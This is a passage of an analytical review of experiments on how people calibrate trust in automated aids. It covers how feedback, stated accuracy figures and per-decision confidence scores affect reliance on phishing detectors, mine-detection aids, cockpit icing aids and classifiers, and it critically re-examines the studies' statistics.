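The order of results affected trust. Both groups used an aid that was right in 75% of trials overall, so a learner who gave every result equal weight would have trusted it equally in either group. A learner who gave recent results more weight would have trusted the improving aid more. Participants trusted the improving aid less, which suggests that their first impressions lasted. However, Biswas and colleagues review other research that found recent results count for more.

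Holland and Neyedli took no trust rating before the first trial of their 2025 experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Their statistical test also seems to treat repeated ratings from the same person as ratings from different people, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. They report 452 degrees of freedom, but a comparison between two groups totalling 80 people would normally have 78. They suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had fallen in the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues. But trust was also stable in the 2024 experiment, which had no feedback.

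Holland and Neyedli (2025) found that performance followed the aid's reliability, especially in the group whose aid became less reliable. They took this as a sign that people kept relying on the aid as it got worse, but they did not measure reliance directly.

### How little 20 results reveal

Even a user who sees every outcome, remembers them all and weighs them perfectly has a further problem, which is that a few results say little about a system's accuracy. Suppose a detector gets 16 of the first 20 websites right. The natural estimate is 80%, but other accuracies could easily have produced the same record. If each result is independent, the chance of exactly 16 successes is

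4,845 × p¹⁶ × (1 − p)⁴

where p is the detector's true accuracy and 4,845 is the number of ways to arrange 16 successes among 20 results. This gives 22% for a detector that is right 80% of the time, 13% for one that is right 70% of the time and 9% for one that is right 90% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 58% to 92%. The record is thus compatible with a detector that is little better than a coin on a two-way choice and with one that rarely fails.

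With so little evidence, a user's trust depends heavily on their starting belief. Two users might see the same 20 results, one having expected 50% accuracy and the other 90%. If each starting belief is worth 10 results, the formula gives updated estimates of 70% and 83%. If the users move only half as far as the formula prescribes, as people did on average in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, they end at 60% and 87%.

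Users' estimates of a detector's accuracy improve slowly as they see more results. If a detector is right about 80% of the time, it takes roughly 60 results to estimate its accuracy to within 10 percentage points either way, and roughly 250 to get within 5. A user who wants to know its accuracy on banks and pharmacies separately needs that many results for each. Learning how often its warnings are right takes even longer. In the earlier example, the detector gave 59 warnings per 1,000 websites, so a user would have to visit about 340 sites to see 20 warnings, and would then have to find out whether each one was right.

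A long record also helps only if the system stays the same while the user collects it. In the Dalhousie experiments, reliability changed every 50 trials, and 50 results are too few to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 10 points. A developer can test a system on thousands of cases before anyone uses it, which is the main argument for telling users the result.

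## Telling users how accurate the system is

A system's stated accuracy is the share of its outputs that its developer says were correct in earlier testing. If a developer tests a phishing detector on 10,000 websites and it classifies 80% of them correctly, luck would rarely shift that figure by more than one percentage point.

An accuracy figure can correct a user's general trust in the detector if it was too high or too low. But the figure is the same for every output, so it can't show the user which outputs are wrong. Without other information, the user does best by always following whichever is more accurate, the detector or their own judgment. If the detector is right on 80% of websites and the user alone on 70%, the user should accept every verdict, even though a fifth of them are wrong.

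### The same accuracy with different errors

Overall accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, which may matter very differently. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, simulated an aid that searches sonar images for naval mines and draws a rectangle around anything it classifies as one. They used it at two settings, each on 100 images, half of which contained a mine, and it was right on 83 images at both.

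| | Fewer alarms | More alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found, of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Miss rate (misses ÷ images with a mine) | 22% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate (false alarms ÷ images without a mine) | 12% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value (correct alarms ÷ all alarms) | 39/45 = 87% | 45/57 = 79% |
| Negative predictive value (correct all-clears ÷ all all-clears) | 44/55 = 80% | 38/43 = 88% |

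Users can't work out the figures they need from "83% accurate". A navy choosing between the settings needs the two error rates, and would probably accept six more false alarms to find six more mines. An operator looking at a rectangle on the screen needs the positive predictive value to judge whether that alarm is likely to be right.

Most alarms will be false if mines are rare, as with the fake websites in the first section. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a mine and the two error rates do not change, only 6% of the aid's alarms will be right at the setting with fewer alarms, and fewer than 4% at the other. The two settings will also no longer have the same overall accuracy, which will be about 88% at the first and 76% at the second. An accuracy figure from a test in which half the images contain mines can therefore mislead a crew at sea, even if it is correct for the test.

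Researchers can also misstate these percentages. In their script, Knocton and colleagues told participants to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of the trials, but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The correct figures for all trials were 6% and 12%, half what participants were told.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

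### Telling users about false alarms

Knocton and colleagues tested whether telling users about the aid's errors helps them. Their 70 participants, mostly young adults from Dalhousie University, used the aid at both settings and got no feedback on their answers. Before each block, the researchers told only one of the two groups how often to expect false alarms.

The uninformed participants were more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms, even though mines were just as common. The informed participants' willingness hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues suggest that people who know about the false alarms pay more attention to each alarm and are more willing to overrule it. The predictive values support this behaviour, since an alarm was weaker evidence of a mine at the setting that produced more alarms.

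However, the information did not make people significantly better at telling mines from empty seabed. The aid itself was little help, since participants were right on 81% and 82% of images with it and on 84% in the second of two blocks without it.

The informed group also reported more trust in the aid. Knocton and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it may not be, because the aid was no more accurate than the participants had become with practice. They propose that future experiments give users the positive predictive value instead, which seems better because an operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct.

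### Description and experience in phishing detection

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from a description, such as a stated percentage, than when they learn them from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Jing Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) tested whether the gap also exists for automated aids.

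In two experiments by Jing Chen and colleagues, participants used a detection system to help them spot phishing emails. The researchers varied the system's reliability, the difficulty of the task, whether participants received a description of the reliability, and whether they received feedback on their decisions. Feedback improved the calibration of both subjective trust (what people said about their trust) and objective trust (what they did with the system's advice). Description raised only subjective trust. Earlier research on this gap between description and experience had mostly concerned rare events, and the researchers conclude that it also applies to common ones.

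Description improved calibration only if participants had trusted the system too little, and its effect is of limited use if they go on treating the system's advice as before. There is some evidence that they expected too little of the system. Proctor and Li (2016), in *A Human Information-Processing Analysis of Online Deception Detection*, summarise an experiment from the same project in which people underestimated the system's reliability even when given a description of it. Description changed their reported trust in the system, while feedback changed their estimates of its reliability.

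This is odd, since a participant who knew the figure could have repeated it. Perhaps some didn't believe it, had forgotten it by the end, or thought the question was about the emails they had just seen. Whatever the reason, an experimenter can't assume that users believe an accuracy figure because they were shown it.

Users also learn more from feedback than how accurate the system is. If they find out whether each email was phishing, they can learn which kinds of email the detector gets wrong and how often their own judgements are right. They may also get better at recognising phishing without its help. Better decisions after feedback may come partly from this skill, so they do not by themselves show that trust is better calibrated.

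### Detectors that only miss and detectors that only cry wolf

Jing Chen, Mishler and Hu then varied the kind of error. They presented the results in 2018 as *Conveying automation reliability and automation error type* and published the journal version in 2021 as *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*. They recruited 510 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant classified 20 emails as phishing or legitimate with recommendations from a detector that was right 60% or 90% of the time. The detector's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. The researchers conveyed the detector's reliability by stating it as an exact percentage or by giving immediate feedback.

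Users who are told only that a phishing detector is 60% accurate can't tell which kind of mistake it makes. Such a detector makes eight mistakes on 20 emails. If they are all false alarms, a user who follows its advice will discard eight genuine emails, but if they are all misses, the user will treat eight phishing emails as safe.

People made more accurate decisions with the more reliable detector and when they received feedback. Description alone did not affect their accuracy, and nor did the type of error. (Chen, Mishler and Hu also list explicit description among the things that improved performance. Both statements can be true if it helped only in combination with something else, such as feedback.)

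Participants agreed less often with the detector that raised false alarms than with the one that missed phishing. When the detectors were 60% accurate, Jing Chen and colleagues considered agreement with the one that missed phishing inappropriately high. Feedback reduced this excess agreement, and they take this as evidence that feedback calibrates trust.

The excess agreement has at least two possible explanations. A false alarm requires action, which gives the user a reason to check it, whereas a miss looks like any other email the detector has cleared. A fake good enough to fool the detector may also fool the user, in which case the two would agree even if the user didn't rely on the detector. This second explanation can't fully account for the agreement, because self-reported trust showed a similar pattern. In either case, users need to find out which all-clears were wrong, and they can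 learn this from feedback but not from an accuracy percentage.

Chen, Mishler and Hu recommend showing both feedback and a description of reliability whenever possible, provided that the aid is reliable. This condition is strange if the goal is calibration, since users of an unreliable aid have a greater need to know how unreliable it is. It makes more sense if the goal is to get people to use the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an aid that is less than about 70–75% reliable can be worse than none. By that rule of thumb, the best advice about an aid that is 60% reliable may be not to use it, although that depends largely on how well people do without it.

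They also conclude that if a system has to be unreliable, false alarms are preferable to misses. That is reasonable for phishing, where discarding a legitimate email usually does less harm than having a password stolen. It may not suit every task, since people can learn to ignore alarms altogether when false ones are frequent. Zhao et al. (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, reviewed two earlier driving studies and found that both kinds of error hurt performance, but that misses seemed to do more harm to performance on a second task.

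### When experience contradicts the stated figure

Users who are told a system's accuracy soon see how it performs in practice, which may not match the stated figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied this situation in three large experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each one, they read about a participant and their date, guessed whether the participant would want to see the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set, and saw a reminder with every prediction. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers built four models that had these accuracies in testing but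 made identical predictions about the 40 dates. After 20 dates, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

The stated accuracy affected both how often people changed their answers to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect shrank after the feedback screen but did not disappear. Everyone saw the same predictions, so people relied to different degrees on advice of the same quality.

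It is unclear how much of the effect should have survived the feedback. Suppose a participant believed the stated figure and gave it the weight of 500 results, the size of the test set. By the updating formula from the previous section, seeing the model get 16 of 20 right would barely change their estimate, moving it from 95% to about 94%, or from 60% to about 61%. But a model that is right 95% of the time would get 16 or fewer of 20 right less than 2% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time would get 16 or more right about 5% of the time. Both groups therefore had some reason to suspect that the test data did not resemble the dates they were shown. Yin and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about stated accuracy in general, since the cases developers test a model on may be very different from those it is used on.

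The second experiment varied the observed accuracy. The stated accuracy still affected trust when the model had been right every time, but had at most a very small effect when the model had been right only 55% of the time. This is roughly how a sensible user would behave. A model that is really right 95% of the time would score 11 out of 20 or worse in only about one in five million sets of 20, so a user who sees that score has little reason to believe a claim of 95%. A perfect score is plausible for a model with a true accuracy of 95% (it happens 36% of the time) or 90% (12%), so the stated figure can still tell the user something.

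Those two experiments could not compare levels of observed accuracy directly, because the dates and the predictions differed between them. A third experiment fixed this and found that observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

Yin and colleagues found that stakes had no effect on trust when they compared people with and without a bonus of $0.10 per correct prediction. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence about decisions in which a mistake would be serious.

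### Knowing one's own accuracy

In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues looked at how each person's trust changed after the feedback screen. The data were consistent with the idea that people compare the model's accuracy with their own and trust it more if it did better, unless it fell well short of its stated accuracy. People are right to make this comparison, but most who read a system's accuracy figure don't know their own accuracy on the same task.

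In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, asking them to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their answer after each step. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation.

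If the AI was also right on about 76% of these puzzles, participants could have raised their accuracy by 39 percentage points by copying it every time, but they gained only about 13. They may not have realised how badly they were doing. Before seeing the AI's answer, they rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average, and each additional point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. That rating seems high for answers that were wrong almost two times out of three, though it can't prove overconfidence because a five-point rating is not a probability.

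Cohen and colleagues gave the 76% figure to every participant, so the experiment can't show whether it increased reliance. People who hadn't seen it might have relied on the AI even less. The result shows only that giving people an accuracy figure well above their own accuracy does not guarantee that they will follow the AI.

### Explaining the figure and changing its wording

People make poor use of accuracy figures, perhaps because percentages mean little to them. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried explaining accuracy with analogies in an experiment on loan approvals. Such an analogy might compare the system to a weather forecast that is right on four days out of five. Familiar analogies made the stated accuracy easier to understand, but He and colleagues conclude that better understanding does not necessarily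 improve people's reliance on the system or the accuracy of the final decisions. This would be expected if the main difficulty is knowing which loans the system got wrong.

Designers can also express the same reliability as a chance of success or a chance of failure. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Jue Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a driving simulator. Thirty people each took 16 trips in an automated car that approached a foggy intersection and suggested either braking or driving on. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Before each trip, participants read a description of the system in words, such as a "relatively high chance of driving task success" or a "relatively low chance" of failure.

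The wording made no significant difference to trust, which averaged 3.47 out of 5 after the positive version and 3.56 after the negative one (p = 0.092). With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

Trust did rise with reliability, from 3.09 in the least reliable car to 4.05 in the most reliable. This rise can't be attributed to the descriptions, because participants also experienced the car's performance and nobody drove without a description. Participants followed 52%, 76% and 100% of the suggestions in the three groups, almost exactly the shares that were right. This match is weak evidence of calibrated trust, because participants also made the right choice on 98% of trips. They could evidently see for themselves whether someone was crossing, so they had little need to trust the car or remember its description.

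Li and colleagues also report that people trusted the car more in situations where it could raise a false alarm than in those where it could miss a pedestrian. However, they give the same test statistic, F = 2.844, for this comparison and for the effect of wording, and call only one of them significant. One of the two reports must be a mistake, so this result is weak evidence about how error types affect trust.

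### Showing users a system's limitations

A developer can also show users how the system goes wrong, either instead of giving them a number or in addition to it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who had no medical role. The participants evaluated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, and all of them learned the system's general accuracy in the introduction. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw examples in which the system was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

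Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers calculated how far these ratings were from several measures of the system's actual performance. Showing examples of high-confidence rather than low-confidence predictions made no difference. Learning about the limitations affected calibration compared with seeing no examples, but only in the ratings of individual cases and only for some of the performance measures. It had no reliable effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire at the end.

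The set of 15 cases a person saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31% of the variance in how well trust in the individual predictions was calibrated, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people notice the quality of the predictions they see, and that this influences them more than what they learn beforehand.

Much of that gap may come from how calibration is calculated. If calibration is the distance between a person's trust rating and the system's performance on the cases they saw, then the set of cases determines the second of those quantities. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose system was right 70% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose system was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of cases would then explain all the variance in calibration without having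 affected anyone's trust. The trust ratings themselves are a fairer test, and the gap there is much smaller, with the set of cases accounting for 6.4% of the variance and the introduction adding 5.4%.

Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. However, participants saw each image and the scores beside it without ever learning whether a prediction was right, so they lacked the feedback that had been decisive in the phishing experiments.

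## Showing how confident the system is in each decision

A confidence score, unlike a stated accuracy, can differ from one decision to the next. If the scores are calibrated, a user can rely on a phishing detector for websites where the score is high and on their own judgement for the rest.

### The acceptance rule

The rule is to accept an output when the system is more likely than the user to be right about that case. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of the websites in one half and 65% in the other, and displays those figures as its confidence. A user working alone is right about 70% in each half.

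| Policy | 95% half | 65% half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accept everything | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Accept only at 95% confidence | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Following the scores is the best of the three policies, but only by 2.5 percentage points:

gain over accepting everything = share of cases in which the user should overrule the system × (user's accuracy − system's accuracy in those cases)

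In the example, this is 50% × (70% − 65%). The scores are useful only if they change what the user should do. A user who was right on 60% of the cases in each half should accept every verdict, so even perfectly calibrated scores would be useless to them.

The rule still works once the user has seen that the verdict conflicts with their own answer. If the user is right with probability u, the system is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then on a yes-or-no question

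chance that the system is right when the two disagree = a × (1 − u) ÷ [a × (1 − u) + u × (1 − a)]

This is 89% for the half with 95% confidence and 44% for the other half. It is above 50% whenever a is greater than u.

Users must compare a confidence score with their own chance of being right, which they have to judge themselves. Suppose the user's 70% accuracy comes from being 90% likely to be right on half of their answers and purely guessing on the other half, with both kinds of answer spread evenly over both halves of the websites. A user who can tell these answers apart should overrule the detector only when its confidence is 65% and their own answer is 90% likely to be right. They would then be right on about 86% of websites.

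People may not judge themselves this well. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions (3.48) about as highly as their trust in a system (3.35), although the system was much better at telling the two kinds of case apart (d′ of 2.6, against 1.79 for participants). They used the system too little.

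### Pilots and in-flight icing

Some of the best-known evidence for showing confidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Pilots handled the ice better when a decision aid gave them accurate information, but when the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots who had no aid. Pilots who could tell when the aid was likely to be wrong might avoid this drop in performance.

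McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots, each of whom flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots learned only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

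The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The last result is surprising because the other group had been told the aid's overall reliability. Similarly, people in the phishing experiment underestimated a detector's reliability even after reading a description of it.

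However, the test favoured the confidence display, because the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). Pilots commonly reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. If there were only two responses, this strategy would make a pilot right in 75% of those cases without using their own judgement. It also meant rejecting the advice in the 25% of cases where it was right. Few real systems give advice that is usually wrong and also label it clearly, so designers should not expect benefits this large from an ordinary confidence display.

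*Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites several other experiments that found benefits, including one by Antifakos and colleagues in which people did better at a memory task when their memory aid showed how uncertain it was. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, people judged the risk from hazardous weather along a flight path using a tool that displayed probabilities. The most accurate version improved their score for probability judgements by 41% compared with no tool, but a version closer to the quality of current forecasts improved it by only 7%. Even with the most accurate version, users' judgements remained much less well calibrated than the tool's.

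### Matching the score instead of following it

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students search simulated radar images for a hidden enemy target. Each image appeared for one second, after which an aid displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present. These scores were calibrated, so 75% of the images scored at 75% contained a target, and likewise for the other two scores.

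When the images were clear, the students reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of them. These rates followed the scores closely, and Spain and Bliss conclude that the students calibrated their compliance to the aid's confidence. But a student with only the scores to go on would be right more often by reporting a target every time at 75% confidence and never at 25% than by matching the scores. That student would be right on 75% of the images in each of those groups. The published averages imply that the students were right on only about 70% of them, even though they also saw the images.

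Spain and Bliss also warn that higher confidence made false alarms more common. On clear images without a target, the students reported one 63% of the time when the confidence was 75%, compared with 26% when it was 25%. Some increase is reasonable, since people should need less evidence to report a target when one is more likely, which leads to more false alarms but fewer misses. The best policy at 75% confidence was to always report a target, which would have increased false alarms even further, to 100% of the images without one.

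The aid's reputation also affected how students used the scores. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced and others read that it was obsolete, although its scores were equally accurate in both cases. On blurred images with a score of 50%, students reported a target 66% of the time with the "advanced" aid and 53% of the time with the "obsolete" one.

### Better-matched reliance without better decisions

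Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied a task in which people and the model had more similar abilities than in much earlier work. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions and could replace each one with the model's. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was correct on similar individuals. The researchers checked that these scores were well calibrated.

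Without confidence scores, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of model confidence. With scores, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the model's prediction. Instead of a score, nine other participants saw a chart of how each attribute had influenced the prediction, and their switching did not follow the model's confidence.

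Showing confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of final decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. Participants were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the model, and were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. They should therefore have accepted every prediction under the acceptance rule, so a low score could only lead them to keep a worse answer. High scores encouraged them to accept good predictions, but they seldom disagreed with the model in those cases, so there were few answers to correct.

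To see the effect of this overlap in the phishing example, suppose the user is still right on 70% of websites overall, but on 80% of the half where the detector is 95% accurate and 60% of the half where it is 65% accurate. The detector is now more accurate than the user on both halves, so the gain from following its confidence falls from 2.5 percentage points to zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe the change in switching as better trust calibration, but they measured reliance. By the acceptance rule, that reliance was not fully appropriate, because participants should have relied on the low-confidence predictions too. Reliance that rises and falls with a system's confidence may look well calibrated even if it does not suit the user's ability.

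The researchers also tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them a person's marital status, which the model for that group did not use. This made no significant difference, perhaps because that model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% in testing). A small improvement would also have been hard to detect with only 36 people in each half of the main comparison.

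### Experiments in which confidence did not help

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels in a task where people had more to contribute. Their 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. An aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned in training that the aid was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, and these figures were accurate.

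Tatasciore and colleagues also varied transparency, meaning information about how the Recommender reached its advice. In the high-transparency condition, students could see which factors, such as rain, it had taken into account and how it had calculated their effects. These students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, compared with 86% in the low-transparency condition. They also decided faster and reported more trust, but they were hardly better at rejecting wrong recommendations (73% compared with 72%).

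The confidence labels had no overall effect. Students who saw them accepted 89% of the right recommendations and rejected 72% of the wrong ones, compared with 88% and 73% for students who didn't. The labels also made no significant difference to decision time, workload or trust.

When the Recommender was labelled "highly confident", the students accepted 91% of its right recommendations and rejected 64% of its wrong ones. When it was labelled "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% of the right ones and rejected 74% of the wrong ones, and took longer to decide. The labels changed how willing the students were to agree, but within each level the students were no better at telling good advice from bad.

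The students also had little accuracy to gain from the labels. In practice missions without the aid, they were right 82% to 84% of the time. By the acceptance rule, they should have accepted all the "highly confident" advice and used their own judgement on the rest, which would have made them right about 86.5% of the time. The published rates imply that students without labels were already right on about 84% of missions, and those with labels on about 85%. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of two percentage points. The result is good evidence that the labels had no large benefit, but weak evidence that they had none.

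Bartlett and McCarley also found no benefit in two earlier papers (2017 and 2019), which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise. Their participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that showed the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) conclude in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, partly from Bartlett and McCarley's work, that people rely more on a better aid but not as much more as they should. The more reliable the aid, the further they fall short of making the best use of it.

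Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence scores with 56 students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid called Caskade recommended a left or right turn in 32 scenarios and was correct in 24 of them. Half of the students saw its confidence as a percentage. They followed 75.3% of the recommendations, compared with 72.2% for those who saw no score, a difference that was not significant. In a Bayesian test, the data were about three times as likely if the scores had no effect as if they had one. The scores also did not significantly affect the students' trust or how safely they steered.

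This is weaker evidence against calibrated scores than it seems, because the scores were not calibrated.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Displayed confidence | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 points across easy, medium and hard scenarios, while its displayed confidence varied by no more than 15. A student who believed the scores would have seen little reason to treat an easy scenario differently from a hard one. The scores may also have been redundant if students could already recognise the hard scenarios. Across both groups, students followed 81% of the recommendations in easy scenarios, 73% in medium ones and 64% in hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues think that the students learned from feedback that the aid made more mistakes on hard problems.

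People can also miss or ignore a clearly displayed warning. In an experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants used a drone to inspect roads for potholes. When bad weather made the drone's automatic inspection less reliable than manual inspection, an on-screen indicator showed a large drop in reliability. Participants who received no further prompt kept using the automatic inspection.

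### Coarse labels, spare time and shared errors

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that their labels may have been too coarse and call for comparisons with numerical scores, but coarse labels are unlikely to explain their result. The Recommender had only two levels of reliability, and the students had learned the percentage each label stood for, so numbers would have added no information. Some students may have forgotten the percentages, but Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from numerical formats either, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores out of ten did not improve accuracy.

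They also suggest that confidence is more useful when people lack time to check the advice. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, who had a second task to do at the same time, performed better with graded alarms, which had a middle level such as "potentially too high", than with on-off alarms. The students in the vehicle experiment had up to 25 seconds per mission, needed about 11 on average, and had nothing else to do. The icing results fit this explanation too, since a pilot on approach is busy.

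But lack of time alone cannot make confidence scores useful. In Spain and Bliss's study, each image disappeared before the score appeared, so the students could not check anything, yet they still did worse than if they had simply followed the score. Pharmer and colleagues' students had only eight seconds to pause the scenario and act, though pausing may have given them longer to think. Tatasciore and colleagues propose a better test, which would use the same task and scores with and without a second task.

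The overlap between human and machine errors is a convincing explanation for the income experiment, and may apply to the ships, where the aid erred on problems that were also harder for people. It cannot explain the vehicle experiment, because the researchers assigned the labels at random among the right recommendations and among the wrong ones, so missions labelled "somewhat confident" were not systematically harder for the students. The students also did much better than the Recommender on those missions, at over 80% compared with 60%.

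Differences in how much users could gain seem to account for more of the pattern than any of these explanations.

| Experiment | Form of confidence | System's accuracy at low confidence | Could users do better at low confidence? | Effect of showing confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Updated graph | 25% | Yes, by rejecting all advice | Fewer stalls |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score out of ten | About 55% | No | No change in accuracy |
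| Tatasciore and colleagues | Two labels | 60% | Yes, but with a small overall gain | No change in accuracy |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Percentage | 59% | Unclear | No change in safety |

Showing confidence clearly helped in only one of the four experiments, the one in which low-confidence advice was usually wrong. This pattern is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the experiments are few and differ in their participants, tasks and displays. A designer can still estimate the possible gain before building a display by testing users and the system separately on the same cases and comparing their accuracy at each level of the system's confidence.

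### Three classifiers of different quality

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied the accuracy of the system. Each of their 135 participants worked with one of three versions of an image classifier, which were less accurate than the average person, about as accurate, or more accurate. Participants sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw all the categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

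| Classifier compared with people | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence was shown | Odds of changing the first answer when confidence was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About equal | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| Better | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Changes in odds can sound larger than they are. For a person who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, 23% lower odds means being right about 64% of the time, and 14% higher odds about 73%. The benefit with the best classifier may be less certain than it looks, because the statistical analysis does not seem to account for each person having given 192 answers.

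Showing confidence can be useful even when a system is inaccurate. Suppose a detector is right on 80% of one half of the websites and 40% of the other, so it is less accurate overall than a user who is right on 70% of both. Without confidence scores, the user does best to ignore the detector and is right 70% of the time. With calibrated scores, the user can accept the detector's decisions on the first half and be right 75% of the time. In principle, good confidence scores can help users more with a weak system than with a strong one, because users have more reason to overrule the weak one.

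The harm with the worst classifier therefore needs another explanation. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out that its scores were also the least well calibrated of the three, so the scores may have misled people. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of misleading scores from that of low accuracy.

The participants who saw confidence also saw the classifier's alternative answers, which is a further complication. Someone who mistook a blurred dog for a cat might notice "dog" in pale green and correct the mistake, while others might abandon a right answer for a wrong alternative. The researchers treat changed answers as a sign of reliance on the classifier, so a person who switched to its second or third choice would also count as relying on it. An experiment that showed only the top choice and its confidence would better isolate the effect of confidence.

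### Recent research

A larger experiment does not settle whether showing confidence helps. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

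Fregosi and colleagues report that participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was well calibrated and by only 2 points when it was not. But they define calibration for each answer separately. They count confidence as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and as miscalibrated in the reverse cases. By this definition, even scores that are calibrated in the usual sense would include miscalibrated cases, since one in ten answers given 90% confidence should be wrong.

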